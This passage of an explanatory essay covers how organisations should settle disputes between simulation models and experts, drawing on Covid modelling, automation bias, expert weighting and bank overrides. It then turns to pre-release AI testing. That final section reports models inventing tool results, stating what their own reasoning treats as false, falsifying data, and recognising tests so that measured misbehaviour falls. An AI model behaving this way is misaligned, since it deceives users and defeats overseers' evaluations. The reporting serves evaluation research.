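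| Scenario for Great Britain | Deaths | Peak need for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times the beds available |
| Sick people isolate, their households quarantine, over-70s reduce contacts | About 250,000 | At least 8 times the beds available |

With much stricter measures, switched on and off for two years as critical-care admissions rose and fell, projected deaths ranged from under 10,000 to more than 100,000. The number depended on the infection rate, the mix of measures and how early they started.

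Report 9's most famous figure, 510,000 deaths, hardly needed a simulation. The report had 81% of the population catching the virus. Multiplying 65 million people by 81%, and then by a fatality rate of 0.9%, gives about 470,000 deaths. Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the Covid inquiry, writes in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four governments in the United Kingdom already knew that up to 80% of people might catch the virus in a reasonable worst case.

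The second row did more to change the argument, because it described roughly the policy the government was planning and showed that even this would overwhelm the hospitals. Ferguson's team had reached that conclusion only days earlier, after using the experience of doctors in Italy and Britain to update the model's estimate of how many patients would need critical care.

### How far did the model move the decision?

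Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that Imperial was never the only source of modelling advice. A committee of modellers compared results from several universities before sending them to ministers, and a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had separately estimated a similar number of deaths under the government's plan. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. The government advised people to avoid contact on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

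Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, told the inquiry that models had not played a big part in moving the government towards lockdown, and Warner's written evidence partly supports him. Simmons reports this in *The Covid Inquiry is exposing lockdown's dodgy models*, although he criticises the models. Cummings and Warner had reasons to play down Report 9 after so much criticism of it, but their account fits the dates. By the middle of March, rising cases, several models and the government's senior scientists all pointed towards stricter measures. The models did more to overturn an earlier plan than to overrule the experts. Hallett rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown, and thinks they should have imposed it a week earlier.

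The modellers could only compare the policies they had thought to include. Graham Medley, who chaired their committee, told the inquiry that they did not know what the government was trying to achieve or would accept, according to openDemocracy. John Edmunds, another member, said they had been slow to study lockdown in detail because they were unsure whether it was politically acceptable. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) attributes this caution to the government's lack of clear objectives. A minister who saw no lockdown among the early results might have concluded that it wouldn't work, when hardly anyone had modelled it.

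The government also lacked an estimate of what the precaution would cost. The Treasury told the inquiry that it could not meaningfully model the overall economic cost of a lockdown, or of doing without one. Hallett points out that the scientific committee had no economic counterpart. Ministers had detailed estimates only of the deaths, so they couldn't apply the cost-loss rule. In October 2020 the prime minister was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". The gap doesn't mean that the lockdown cost too much, but an official who thought it did had no comparable analysis to put beside the epidemic models.

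Ministers also heard less disagreement than there was among the scientists. The minutes of the scientists' meetings gave the consensus view, left out minority opinions and only occasionally rated the group's confidence. Mark Woolhouse, who had worked on the foot-and-mouth models, told the inquiry that this gave ministers too few options. Hallett concludes that the consensus was useful on balance, because a prime minister who heard conflicting experts would probably have asked which one to believe. But she wants future minutes to state the level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties.

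### Checking the code

Imperial released a cleaned-up version of its program in spring 2020. Software engineers criticised it as old and untidy, and some found that it could give different results when they ran it twice with the same settings. Stephen Eglen, a Cambridge scientist who checks whether other researchers' programs reproduce their results, then ran it. Most of his figures were within 5% of those in Report 9, a difference far too small to affect the comparison between 510,000 deaths and 250,000.

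Wouter Edeling, Hamid Arabnejad and colleagues went beyond verification in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021) and tested how well the program described the epidemic. Of its 940 parameters, they found 19 that affected the results most. The program could amplify uncertainty in those inputs up to threefold in its output. Even when they allowed for this uncertainty, the results fitted the recorded deaths poorly, which suggests that the model also had structural errors or that the simulated policies differed too much from the real ones. The critics of the code were right to distrust the model's precision, but uncertain inputs were a stronger reason for distrust than untidy programming.

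### Why nobody can mark the 510,000 right or wrong

Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, a condition it called unlikely. That condition was never met, so the actual number of deaths can neither confirm nor refute the projection, although people often compare the two to argue that the model exaggerated. According to BBC News, just under 227,000 people in the United Kingdom have died with Covid-19 listed as a cause. This is closer to the 250,000 in the second scenario, but only by coincidence, because Britain had several lockdowns, new variants and a vaccine, none of which was in that scenario.

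Anyone can check a forecast afterwards against what happened. A conditional projection estimates what would happen under a certain policy, so a government that reads it and chooses a different policy removes the only direct test. If the town in the first section closed its schools because a model predicted 1,660 people ill at once, and only 300 fell ill, it couldn't tell directly whether the model was wrong or the closure had worked. The bail judges' detentions were similarly hard to assess, because no one could observe what the detained defendants would have done if released.

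Hallett found that ministers failed to grasp the difference between a scenario and a forecast. In autumn 2020 the government used draft worst-case scenarios as part of its public case for a second lockdown. When the deaths in those scenarios didn't happen, newspapers and politicians accused the modellers of bad forecasting.

The inquiry then made a similar mistake. The summary of its 2025 report said modelling "has established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation objected in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" overstated the certainty. It also found that the summary had misdescribed the modelled scenario. The modellers had moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the compulsory lockdown, so the 23,000 was not the effect of an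 earlier lockdown alone. The inquiry's secretary accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the wording was too definitive, but said the finding on timing rested on all the evidence. That is a fair defence of the broad conclusion, but not of the 23,000 figure.

Researchers can still test parts of a conditional projection by measuring some of its assumptions later. A survey of antibodies in more than 100,000 people in England put the death rate among those infected in the first wave at about 0.9%, the same figure Report 9 had used.

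Modellers can also rerun the old program with the policy that was adopted, as Ken Rice, Ben Wynne and colleagues did in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020). The program reproduced the first wave well when they assumed that each infected person initially infected about 3.5 others, whereas Report 9 had assumed at most 2.6. This suggests that Imperial underestimated how fast the virus was spreading, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. The evidence is weaker than a successful forecast, because the team chose 3.5 after seeing the deaths.

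A third test uses short forecasts. Most people who will die of an infection in the next week have already caught it, so a new policy can hardly affect the number. A modelling team can therefore build up a record of forecasting next week's deaths whatever the government does. But a good record is only weak evidence that the team can predict the effect of closing schools. The hardest part of that prediction is how people will behave. As Hallett notes, models typically hold behaviour constant unless a policy changes it, whereas in 2020 people often changed it on their own. If many would have stayed at home without an order, a model that leaves this out will overstate both the deaths without a lockdown and the benefit of having one.

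### The cases people remember

Counting these episodes and those at Vajont, off Newfoundland, at NASA and at Fukushima would not show how often models are right, because people remember cases for their results. Suppose that in 1,000 disputes a model warns of disaster, the experts disagree, and the organisation does nothing. The model is right in 100 of them. Historians and public inquiries cover 50 of those disasters and two of the 900 cases in which nothing happened. A reader would find 52 dismissed warnings, 50 of them correct, and conclude that the model was right 96% of the time, when it was right only 10% of the time.

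When a government heeds a warning by taking a cheap precaution and no disaster follows, nobody has much reason to investigate. If the precaution is expensive, there will be an inquiry whether or not the model was right, and critics can point out that the disaster never came. The records therefore contain many disasters that followed dismissed warnings and many disputes over expensive precautions, but very few cases in which an engineer correctly explained why an alarming result was wrong.

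A single well-documented case can still show how something goes wrong. Vajont shows that a scale model made with the wrong material can make a deadly slope look safe, and the ash closure shows that a dispute over a model can really be about a limit. Decision-makers can learn from such cases what to check. To learn how often models beat experts, researchers need records that include the routine cases, such as the hurricane centre's score for every forecast or the bail court's 37,855 decisions. Nobody has a comparable record of governments deciding whether to shut an airspace or cull a county's sheep.

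## How should an organisation settle a disagreement between a model and its experts?

An organisation can build a record of its disputes if it decides in advance who may overrule whom, on what grounds, and what they must write down. The rules have to counter two opposite habits. Automation bias is deferring to a machine's output even when better evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is abandoning a model after seeing it make a mistake, even if people make bigger ones.

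### Deferring to the machine

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. They tracked a moving target, watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever an event occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges or map. The students knew that the instruments were always right and the aid wasn't, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.92 times out of six.

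The students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were correct when the real figure was 94%. Asking staff whether they trust a model is therefore a poor way to find out whether they will check it. The aid also raised the students' overall score from 84 to 89 out of 100, so they would have done worse without it.

Experience only partly protects experts from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

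| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the AI was simulated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study in which the typical reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked scans as clear. Eye-tracking showed that readers also spent less time looking at those scans. The AI's output seems to have affected both how hard they searched and how they judged what they saw.

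General training doesn't fully protect experts from a model's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. Doctors given advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. In another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors faced similar errors. Those who also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4. Warnings about specific results may therefore help more than general training.

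### Abandoning the model after an error

For *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people forecast either the success of business students or the number of airline passengers from each American state. In four of them, each participant first saw the results of a statistical model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay.

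The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the students and 90 to 97% larger in forecasts about the passengers. But participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't. In three of the four experiments, this was clearly true even of those who had just seen it beat a person. Watching the model err lowered confidence in it in every experiment, whereas watching a person err lowered confidence in the person in only one. Publishing results that show the model is more accurate may therefore not persuade staff to use it.

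People are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), participants predicted pupils' percentile rankings in a maths test, knowing that the model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger online experiment, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by up to 2. The people who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model.

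The participants were students and online workers, not experienced professionals, and the model always forecast better than they did. A tight limit on adjustments would have stopped child-welfare staff in Allegheny County from correcting scores that a computer glitch had made wrong. An organisation could instead let experts make small adjustments freely and ask for reasons only for large ones.

Many simulations are set aside before anyone disputes their results. Harper, Mustafee and Yearworth (2020), in *Facets of Trust in Simulation Studies*, cite a review of healthcare simulations which found that hospitals and other users had put only 14% of the results into practice. They argue that trust develops while modellers and users work on a model together. This is a good reason to involve experts early, though users may also come to trust a weak model because they like the modeller.

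### Testing the experts

When experts disagree with a model, they often disagree with one another too. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a form of expert elicitation that weights experts' answers by tested skill instead of seniority. As Cooke and Colson (2015) explain in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, the experts answer the real question along with about ten test questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers can check. For each question, an expert usually gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

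Suppose the dam owner asks a geologist and a hydrologist how many litres per second will seep through the rock when the reservoir is full. She also asks each of them ten test questions about other dams.

| | Geologist | Hydrologist |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | 60 | 50 |
| 90% range | 30 to 90 | 44 to 56 |
| Test answers below the range | 1 | 3 |
| In its lower part | 4 | 2 |
| In its upper part | 4 | 2 |
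| Above the range | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Weight | 99% | 1% |

If an expert's ranges are right, 5% of the answers should fall below them, 45% in each part and 5% above. Write p for these expected shares and s for the actual ones. The analyst calculates

2 × 10 × the sum of s × ln(s/p)

This comes to 0.89 for the geologist and 15.0 for the hydrologist. A standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts each figure into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that an expert whose ranges were right would do at least this badly by chance.

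The information score is higher for narrower ranges. It is the sum of p × ln(p/r), where r is the share of all plausible values that each part covers. Plausible values run from 0 to 120 litres, and each of the geologist's four parts covers a quarter of that range, so the geologist's score is 0.37. To keep the example short, we assume both experts were equally informative on the test questions.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The hydrologist's ranges are much narrower, but the true value fell outside them six times out of ten, so he gets almost no weight. If the dam's drains can carry 60 litres per second, the geologist puts the chance that the flow exceeds that at 50% and the hydrologist at about 5%. A plain average gives 27%, while Cooke's weights give almost 50%.

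An organisation can test a simulation the same way if it produces ranges. A few test questions at other depths would have shown that the dam model, which left out the cracks, gave ranges that were too narrow.

Testing experts is worthwhile because many do badly. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Their *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) compared Cooke's weights with a plain average. The weights did better in all but one of the 33 studies, but only when the analysts set and judged them on the same questions.

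On questions held back for testing, the plain average was more statistically accurate than Cooke's weights. Even when the weights were based on 80% of the questions, they reached only 75% of the average's accuracy score, though they were about twice as informative. An organisation that uses them gets narrower ranges but gives up some reliability. That may be a poor trade for the dam owner, who most needs to know how bad the seepage could be.

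Ten questions are also very few. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time still has a 7% chance of missing three or more out of ten. Skill on questions with known answers may not carry over to an unprecedented event. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding, so it suits a decision that an organisation can prepare for over weeks. Even then, the owner should also look at the plain average of the experts' answers, and be wary if it leads to a different choice.

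### Independent challenge in banks

Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses, and the people who use a flawed model can profit from it. The US regulator OCC (2011) therefore told banks to have models checked by staff who have no stake in the result and who have explicit authority to take problems to senior managers. In a covering letter, the Federal Reserve said that challenging a model effectively depends on incentives, competence and influence. *Columbia*'s engineers were competent but had too little influence to get the shuttle photographed.

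Under the 2011 guidance, banks were also to document overrides, in which staff ignored, altered or reversed a model's output, and track how those decisions turned out. Frequent overrides, or overrides that kept improving the results, were a sign that the model needed rebuilding. The regulators added that managers rarely challenge an output that benefits them.

The regulators withdrew that text on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of independent challenge but has no passage on overrides. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't cover generative AI. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The old passage on overrides is still a good guide for other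 organisations, because it treats an expert's override as a prediction that somebody should later check.

### The Bank of England after Bernanke

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after inflation had risen far above the Bank's predictions. He criticised ageing models that staff adjusted using their own judgement, and the Bank's heavy reliance on one central forecast. If staff adjust a model until its output looks plausible to the committee that sets interest rates, a match between that output and the committee's own view shouldn't reassure the committee.

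investingLive's *BoE Gov. Bailey committed to acting on Bernake's recommendations* (2024) lists the main proposals. Bernanke wanted the Bank to replace or overhaul its main model, give the central forecast less prominence and publish scenarios alongside it. He also wanted it to drop its fan charts, which show uncertainty as shaded bands. He warned that small quarterly revisions could delay recognition of a bigger change in the economy.

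The Bank promised a phased upgrade, according to City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*. Its staff have since simulated the best interest-rate policy for each of several cases. They also examined what would happen if the committee followed the policy for one case but a different case occurred, as Continuum Economics' *BoE* describes. This resembles Lempert's search for plans that do acceptably well under many assumptions.

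The Bank of England still publishes a central forecast. In the February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, it was a baseline for the committee's majority, with scenarios for how it might prove wrong. In April, with the war in Iran disrupting energy prices, the Bank published three scenarios and no single forecast. By July it had brought the central projection back, alongside scenarios and simulations of different policies. Pill says in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world* that reforms of this kind have "no clear stopping rule".

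The scenarios let committee members say beforehand what would change their minds. In May, investingLive (2026) reported that Swati Dhingra saw no need for higher rates if the middle scenario came about. Sarah Breeden said the Bank might have to act quickly if the conflict dragged on and pushed up prices more widely. The Bank also publishes disagreement. Its July report opens with the 6–3 vote and the rate the three dissenters wanted. The minutes of Britain's pandemic advisers, by contrast, left out minority opinions.

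### Simulations in court

American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert's evidence, including a simulation. Under the Frye test, from a 1923 case, scientists in the relevant field must generally accept the technique. Under the Daubert test of 1993, which federal courts use, the judge also considers whether the technique has a known error rate and standards for its use, and whether it fits the facts of the case. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 adds that the expert must have enough data and must have used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that the side offering the evidence must show that the evidence more likely than not meets these conditions.

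Judges are less demanding when somebody challenges a government agency's model. *Policy Issues Associated with Using Simulation to Assess Environmental Impacts* (Uchitel and Tanana, 2014) finds that judges often defer because they feel unable to assess the science, and cites criticism that some assume a mathematical model must be correct. In a 1993 case, a court accepted the US Forest Service's use of a model on condition that the agency reveal its data and assumptions, consider public comments, and make the final decision itself.

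Courts have rejected models whose assumptions contradicted known facts or that didn't suit the activity being modelled. Agencies have also lost cases when they refused to answer criticism of a model's methods. An organisation can overrule a model on the same three grounds, since a manager who isn't a modeller can check them. She can apply the same tests to an expert who relies on experience.

### A workable procedure

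The experts and the modellers should write down their forecasts before either group sees the other's. In one of the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who saw the model's forecast first ended up about 8 percentiles from it on average, compared with about 19 for people who forecast without seeing it. Following the model helped there because its forecasts were better than theirs, but an expert who follows a model is less likely to catch its mistakes. The two groups can then talk and revise their forecasts, as long as somebody keeps the originals.

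The organisation should also list in advance the acceptable grounds for a large override. The case may lie outside the validated range, an input may be out of date, or the model may omit something that the expert can name. The expert must then state the new fact, like the professor's broken leg, so that someone else can check it.

In the harbour town, the captain might want to overrule the flood model because he thinks silt has built up. The record could look like this.

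| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast | Peak of 300 cm, 0.1% chance of passing the 330 cm wall |
| Captain's forecast | Peak of 360 cm, 93% chance of passing the wall |
| Ground for override | The model's survey of the harbour is out of date |
| New fact | A dredger ran aground yesterday where the chart shows deep water |
| Check | A boat crew can measure the channel in two hours |
| Modeller's dissent | Silt would raise the peak by 10 cm at most |
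| Decision | The mayor evacuates the seafront |
| Outcome | Peak of 335 cm: the model missed by 35 cm and the captain by 25 |

The mayor should read the modeller's objection in his own words rather than a summary. If she decides against the captain, she should read the captain's objection in the same way. At NASA, a manager's summary left out the engineers' most important warning about the Crater model.

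A weakness of this procedure is that some experts can't explain what they know. A doctor may sense that an illness is behaving differently but have no new fact to enter. She can still record a forecast, and if her unexplained forecasts keep beating the model's, her judgement deserves more weight. Until then, her unease still justifies ordering a test.

One storm is weak evidence of whether the captain or the model is more accurate. If they were equally accurate, the captain would have only a 2% chance of making the closer forecast in at least 15 of 20 storms. Few towns see 20 dangerous storms in a decade, so the harbour office should also score forecasts of ordinary high tides. It should include every disagreement, whether or not it changed a decision, and score quantities that precautions can't alter, such as the height of the water.

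If people had to do paperwork only when they overrode the model, following it would always be easier, which would encourage automation bias. When the stakes are high, the person who accepts the model's result should also sign a short statement explaining why it applies. The evidence required should also depend on the costs, as in the cost-loss rule.

### When there is no time

Emergency staff may object to filling in forms while the water is rising, so the town can do most of the work beforehand, including choosing the grounds for an override and naming the person who decides. On the night, the captain needs to give only his forecast and one sentence of explanation, and a clerk can complete the record the next day. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's new guidance, a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank tells people about the model's limitations and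 restricts or closely monitors its use.

Skipping consultation sometimes saves little useful time. If NASA had required dissent to reach the person who decides, its managers would have needed to make only a phone call when they dropped the request for pictures of *Columbia*.

A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse can't wait even for that. The rules should let her pull her crew out at once, whatever a model predicts, and colleagues can review the decision afterwards. In slower emergencies, a hurried override should expire after a fixed time, perhaps 12 hours, unless the person in charge renews it with a full record.

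## How well do pre-release tests predict what an AI model will do?

A company that tests an AI model before releasing it is running a simulation. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for users' requests, and use its responses to predict how it will respond to users. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program. A behavioural test measures what it tends to do, such as how often it claims to have finished a job when it hasn't. In both kinds of test, people choose the tasks, the tools and the marking scheme, and those choices are assumptions about the world outside the test, like the infection rate in an epidemic model.

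Developers can validate a pre-release test in the same way as a hurricane forecast, by writing down a prediction, releasing the model and counting how often the predicted behaviour occurs. Most tests don't allow this because they produce a score instead of a prediction. If a model gives unsafe answers to 6% of the prompts that testers picked for their difficulty, the rate in ordinary use will probably be far lower, but nobody can tell from the 6% how much lower.

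### Replaying old conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI developed to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. The team picks messages at random from users' real conversations with an existing model and deletes everything after them. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another AI model, the grader, checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results. If the grader flags 25 replies in 100,000 as hateful, the team forecasts the same rate after release. Once the model is released, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with it and compares the two rates.

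The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. It made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it finalised its forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The team compared it with a set of hard prompts from OpenAI's safety tests, which testers had selected because earlier models handled them badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven, about as many as guessing would. In three of the hard prompts' six misses, neither model had failed on any prompt, so the scores gave no direction. The gap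 was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times more common than others, so anyone who knew which ones were common would get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change from the previous model's rates.

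In a planned formal comparison, Williams and colleagues found no overall gain from the simulation over that simple assumption. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed a lot but only three of the nine whose rates changed little. A developer can't use the simulation only for rates that are about to change a lot, because nobody knows before a release which ones those are.

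The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
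| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the source of most of its largest errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The rates still didn't match the real ones, so the fault lay mainly in the replica of ChatGPT's software, not in the choice of conversations. The replica, like Ghetti's gravel at Vajont, behaved differently from the real thing. The team estimates that with a perfect replica its largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

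OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10, a typical forecast is about 7 or 15. That is accurate enough to be useful for many decisions. But a developer who sees an alarming forecast cannot tell whether it is a typical one or another case like calculator hacking.

The simulation might also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew about when it ran the search.

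The team also reported two mistakes it found after seeing the outcomes. One had made the forecasts from hard prompts look worse than they were, and the other had understated one of the previous model's rates. The simulation beat the hard prompts for eight of nine kinds of content before the corrections and for six afterwards.

### Where the forecasts apply

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded OpenAI's own staff, companies on ChatGPT Enterprise, software that reaches the model through OpenAI's programming interface, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They therefore validated their method only on ordinary chat, not on agents. An agent that can delete a company's files may do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer.

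Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools. If the unreleased model tries to delete a file, the testers can't let it delete a real one. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, the team had another AI model make up each tool's response. At first, a third model trying to tell real work from simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the tool simulator a copy of the original code, past tool responses and the record of what had really happened, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would give.

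One forecast for coding agents has since come true. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report released with the model, that the simulation predicted more serious unwanted actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored use by its own staff, it found an increase of similar size. But it could not fairly score its earlier chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation in the meantime.

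Another weakness of the forecasts is that scoring them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. The same grader marks the replies before and after release, so a forecast can look perfect even if the grader misses half of the lies each time. To judge honesty, the grader reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did. A future forecast could therefore predict a fall in lying, and the count after release could appear to confirm it, when only the evidence of lying had declined.

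Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use public ones to run an independent check, though it is less accurate than the developer's own. When the team tried its method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used recent ChatGPT conversations.

### What a clean test can't rule out

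The behaviours in the table occur often enough to count. The worst failures may be so rare that testers never see one. If each reply has an independent chance p of failing, then for N replies

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if testers see no failures in N trials, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

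After 100,000 clean replies, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages could have up to 30,000 failures. There may be none, but the test can't show that. To bring the limit down to one failure per billion messages, testers would need three billion clean replies.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the limit doubles to 60,000.

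OpenAI accepts that its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour the simulation missed could therefore occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, while a billion real conversations would include about 100.

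Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by looking where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous subjects, and all the serious failures happen in those. If testers take all 100,000 trials from that 1% and see no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole service is 1% of 3 in 100,000. That is 300 failures in a billion messages, instead of 30,000. The team suggests sampling this way for future versions. The limit could be too low if some serious failures began in conversations that nobody had thought dangerous.

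Developers still need hard prompts and people who deliberately attack the model, because one bad reply proves that a failure can happen. However, these tests are poor at predicting how often failures happen in everyday use, and a failure remains possible no matter how many replies are clean.

### When the model can tell it is a test

An AI model may respond differently if it detects a test, unlike a bridge, which carries its load the same way when an engineer is watching. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested.

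Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of conventional tests. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. One of the six groups tempts models to cheat. GPT-5.2 identified every record in that group as a test when asked, but while doing the tasks it had explicitly reasoned that it was being tested for good behaviour in only 1.2% of them. So a model that rarely mentions being tested may still be able to recognise the test.

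A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly lower the rate of misbehaviour that testers measure. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of the cases it takes for real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 41% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 5.9%. If it recognises 99%, they will measure 0.1%.

Apollo Research, an independent laboratory, found little misbehaviour when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, the true rate in those instructed runs was below 0.015%. But this limit applies only to that scenario, and the model may have known it was artificial. Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of its samples from Astra, and in 50.6%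 when it let the model reason for as long as possible. According to OpenAI, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence of good or bad conduct, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only a few days to test it.

OpenAI's replayed tasks now also prompt more remarks about being tested. When the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Several different models had done that work, so the replay may not account for the whole difference. Astra received 34 flags for serious unwanted actions, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage remained about the same when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness. This makes it less likely that Astra did better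 only because it knew about the test, but the model could have recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

The trend has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded or monitored respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and not just safer, as most people would expect. Because the error can go in either direction, testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin.

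The models that scored better on those tests still tended to behave better in real use. This difference between ranking and calibration also mattered for doctors' estimates of risk. A developer could use such a test to pick the safer of two models, but not to decide whether either is safe enough.

### From a written test to a laboratory

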